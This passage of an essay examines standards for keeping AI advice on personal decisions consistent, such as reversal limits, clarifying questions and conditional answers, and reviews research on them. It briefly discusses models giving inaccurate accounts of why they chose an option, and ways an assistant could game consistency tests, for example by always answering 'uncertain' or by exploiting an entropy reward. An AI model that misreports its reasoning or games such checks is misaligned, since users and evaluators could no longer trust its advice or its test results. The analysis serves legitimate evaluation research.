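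These findings are a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from an assistant, but they don't show how much inconsistency to allow. There is no obvious way to compare a gap between two underwriters' prices with a difference between answers of yes, no and uncertain. The people who judged the Reddit dilemmas were more consistent across opposite questions than any of the models, but they were not professional advisers. Researchers could get a useful baseline by giving one wording of the nurse's question to half of a group of career counsellors and the other wording to the rest, since a counsellor who saw both would recognise the second. If assistants then varied less than the counsellors, a developer could fairly say that switching to an assistant had made the advice more consistent, although the counsellors' variation would still be a fault.

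### A limit on reversals

A stability standard could limit reversals between yes and no, since these are the changes most likely to do harm. The limit could be stricter for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo. Following bad advice to take an evening course wastes a few months, while a patient who is wrongly advised to refuse an operation may not get another chance to have it.

The test counts reversals over many equivalent pairs, and a lower limit on the reversal rate requires more pairs. If the true rate were 1%, an evaluator would see no reversals in 299 independent pairs only about 5% of the time, so that result is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The hypothetical limits below show how quickly the required number of pairs grows.

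| Decision | Highest reversal rate allowed | Pairs needed if none reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an evening course | 5% | 59 |
| Resigning without another offer | 1% | 299 |
| Refusing a potentially life-saving operation | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testing against the strictest limit is practical when software writes and grades the pairs, but people would have to check that thousands of pairs are equivalent. The pairs must also resemble what users ask, since a developer could otherwise fill the test with easy cases in which wording hardly matters.

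Counting all reversals equally may be too strict, since a reversal does the nurse little harm if her reasons really are balanced. But a model's apparent indecision should not excuse a reversal, because the model may have failed to account for a decisive reason.

The larger weakness is that changes to or from "uncertain" don't count as reversals. As a group, the models in the gain-loss benchmark would meet a 1% limit on reversals despite all their category changes. An assistant that always answered "uncertain" would never reverse, and would meet the previous standard too.

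The remedy is to include cases on which competent advisers agree, such as a suspected stroke or the partner who tracks the writer's phone and restricts her friendships. An assistant would have to give the agreed answer in, say, 95% of these cases and stay below the limit on the rest. These cases would also catch an assistant whose advice is stable but wrong, though not on decisions like the nurse's, which have no agreed answer.

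### Asking before answering

A third standard would require the assistant to ask when its recommendation depends on something the user has left unclear. If the nurse never mentions her savings, for example, the assistant may guess that they would last four months under one wording of her question and a year under another, and give different advice as a result.

The rule has a simple form. Asking is worthwhile when

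chance that the reply changes the advice × cost of following the wrong advice > cost of asking

In 2025, OpenAI told its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience to the user of being asked a question. By default, the models were to attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task was too ambiguous. A wrong assumption in advice about resigning from a job could be that harmful. Another reason to ask first in such cases is that a person who has already read a recommendation may shape her reply to fit it.

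An evaluator doesn't need to know the right advice to test whether an assistant asks the right questions. She takes a complete scenario, removes one fact, and has the assistant answer with each of several plausible values in its place. If the recommendation changes with the value, the assistant should ask about that fact when it is missing. If the recommendation stays the same, asking wastes the user's time. The test counts both missed and needless questions, and a developer can't improve both counts by making the assistant ask about everything.

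日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a related case in the 2026 Spec. A user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it immediately and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding. The same problem arises when an investor's answer about risk has changed, and in that case a clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted swing.

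However, most personal decisions depend on several unclear facts. A person deciding whether to leave a partner could face a dozen reasonable questions before getting any help, and the debiasing experiment lost more than a third of the participants who had to use the question-asking chatbot. The assistant's choice of questions can also depend on how the user words the request. If "Should I leave my job?" prompts questions about what is wrong with the job and "Should I stay in my job?" prompts questions about what is good about it, the assistant will collect different facts and may reach different conclusions, even if it never guesses at a missing fact.

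### Saying what would change the advice

An assistant can avoid a long interview by giving a conditional answer. It might tell the nurse to stay until she has an offer, and add that its advice would be different if she had a year's savings. She can then correct a wrong assumption, see how much the recommendation depends on her situation, and come back when her situation changes.

Such a statement is only useful if it is true, and models do not reliably report the reasons for their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* by having four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every pair involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered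 most.

The researchers then worked out from 400 other problems how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They fitted the equation

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ βf df

where p is the probability of choosing option A, df is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f, and βf is the weight of that attribute. The logit turns a probability into a score that can take any value. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety 1.2 and durability 0.4, with β₀ at zero. If A is one level better on efficacy and durability and one level worse on safety, the score is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.7, and the model should choose A about 67% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it counts as the inferred driver.

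The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy.

Part of the mismatch comes from the method. The researchers inferred the driver from the choice their equation predicted, but in about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option and would naturally give a different reason. If every match occurred where the prediction was right, the match rate among those cases would be about 76%, which is still too low for someone relying on a stated reason to decide whether to resign. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases, and it was seldom the inferred driver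 either. Models seem able to disregard an irrelevant detail listed in a table, but they may be worse at disregarding a verb or a tone of voice, which are not listed as attributes.

An evaluator can check the statement by changing the nurse's savings to a year and asking again. If the advice stays the same, the assistant has misinformed her. The evaluator should also change things the assistant did not mention, including the wording of the question. A developer could also build the statement from such trials instead of relying on the model's own explanation. Testing ten facts five times each would take 50 extra runs per answer, which might be reasonable for a decision about surgery but not for every question about a gym membership.

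### Options without a recommendation

A fifth standard would have the assistant set out the options without recommending one when the extra runs show that the model has no settled view. The system would put several rewordings of the user's question to the model in the background and compare the recommendations. It would release a recommendation only if they agreed, and otherwise give the user a balanced comparison of the kind that the decision-aid criteria describe.

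Under a stability standard, an assistant would withhold only recommendations that could easily have been different, which are the least useful to the user. It could still tell someone to leave an abusive partner or call an ambulance. This is narrower than OpenAI's August 2025 approach, under which ChatGPT would withhold its answer on high-stakes personal questions however sure it was.

The result of the check also depends on chance. Suppose the system asks five times and recommends only if all five answers match. A model that recommends staying 90% of the time would pass the check 59% of the time, so the nurse might get a recommendation on Monday and a list of options on Tuesday. A model that recommends staying only 70% of the time would still pass 17% of the time. More background runs and a looser threshold would help, but each answer would cost more.

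A stable bias is a more serious problem. If the model favours inaction however the question is worded, the background answers will agree, and the system will release the biased recommendation with more apparent justification than before. A reply that withholds a recommendation can still favour one option through its choice of what to compare, and it may be the least helpful response for someone with nobody else to ask.

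### Training for consistency

All five standards are for evaluating an assistant's behavior. Developers also need a way to change that behavior, such as rewarding consistency during training. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried this on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, using male and female versions of real questions about jobs and investments.

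In each training step the model writes several replies to both versions. A program scores each reply and adjusts the model so that replies with above-average scores become more likely. The score is

R = αH + βF

where α and β are weights that add up to 1. H is the entropy of the reply, a measure of how varied its symbols are, which the researchers use as a stand-in for how much information it contains. F is higher when the two versions have similar entropy. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

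Two replies can contain equal information, as measured by entropy, and give opposite advice. Ignoring capitals, "Stay, do not leave" and "Leave, do not stay" contain the same words and letters, so their entropy is identical. A model that sent one to men and the other to women would earn the full reward for consistency. High entropy also does not mean that a reply is helpful, since random characters would score well.

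The reported improvement is also slight. On job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 (4.35 and 4.56) to 0.03 (4.45 and 4.48). Neither gap was statistically significant before training. Of the 26 individual investment questions, one had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards, while chance alone would produce about one.

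The general method could still work with a better reward. A second model could record what each reply recommends, and the developer could reward agreement across equivalent pairs. This would bring back the problem of the assistant that always says "uncertain", because a model can most easily agree with itself by never committing to a recommendation. It could also entrench mistakes, because if a model is right more often under one wording than another, a reward for agreement alone doesn't favor the better answers. The training set would need cases with agreed answers, for the same reason that the limit on reversals did, and pairs in which a relevant fact changes and the advice should change too.

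Prabhune and colleagues accept that some variation is desirable. They want identical answers about company policies, insurance terms and loan eligibility, but different ones for a student who is struggling or a patient who is pregnant. They argue that personalisation needs an explicit and legitimate reason, and that differences should not simply emerge from the model. This test is close to asking whether the user could accept the reason, and someone still has to decide the hard cases, such as whether age should affect advice about changing jobs.

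### Whether stable advice makes lives more alike

If training succeeds and every nurse who describes a disliked manager and four months' savings is told to stay in her job, more of them may stay. Fewer may go travelling or retrain as teachers, and their lives may become more similar. Society loses something when fewer people try unusual paths, including knowledge of how those paths turn out.

The standards require the same advice only when the relevant facts are the same, and what a person wants from her life is one of those facts. A nurse who longs to teach and a nurse who values security should often hear different things. Advice is likely to become uniform when users say little about themselves, as in the short requests people wrote for financial advice, and the assistant fills the gaps by assuming one typical person. Tolerating unstable answers would vary the advice at random, giving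 the nurse who values security the would-be teacher's recommendation about as often as the reverse. Asking users what matters to them would produce more variety than that, and the variety would follow the differences between them.

Choices with limited places are the exception. If 100 nurses in one city ask where to move and the assistant sends all of them to a hospital with ten vacancies, 90 will be disappointed, although the advice was reasonable for each nurse. Randomly recommending one of several suitable hospitals to each nurse would serve them better. Both the opening equation and the condition from Dwork and colleagues allow this because they compare probabilities, and every nurse with the same facts would have the same chance of each recommendation. The assistant should then tell each nurse that other hospitals would suit her equally well, so that she does not mistake a random choice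 for a judgment about her.
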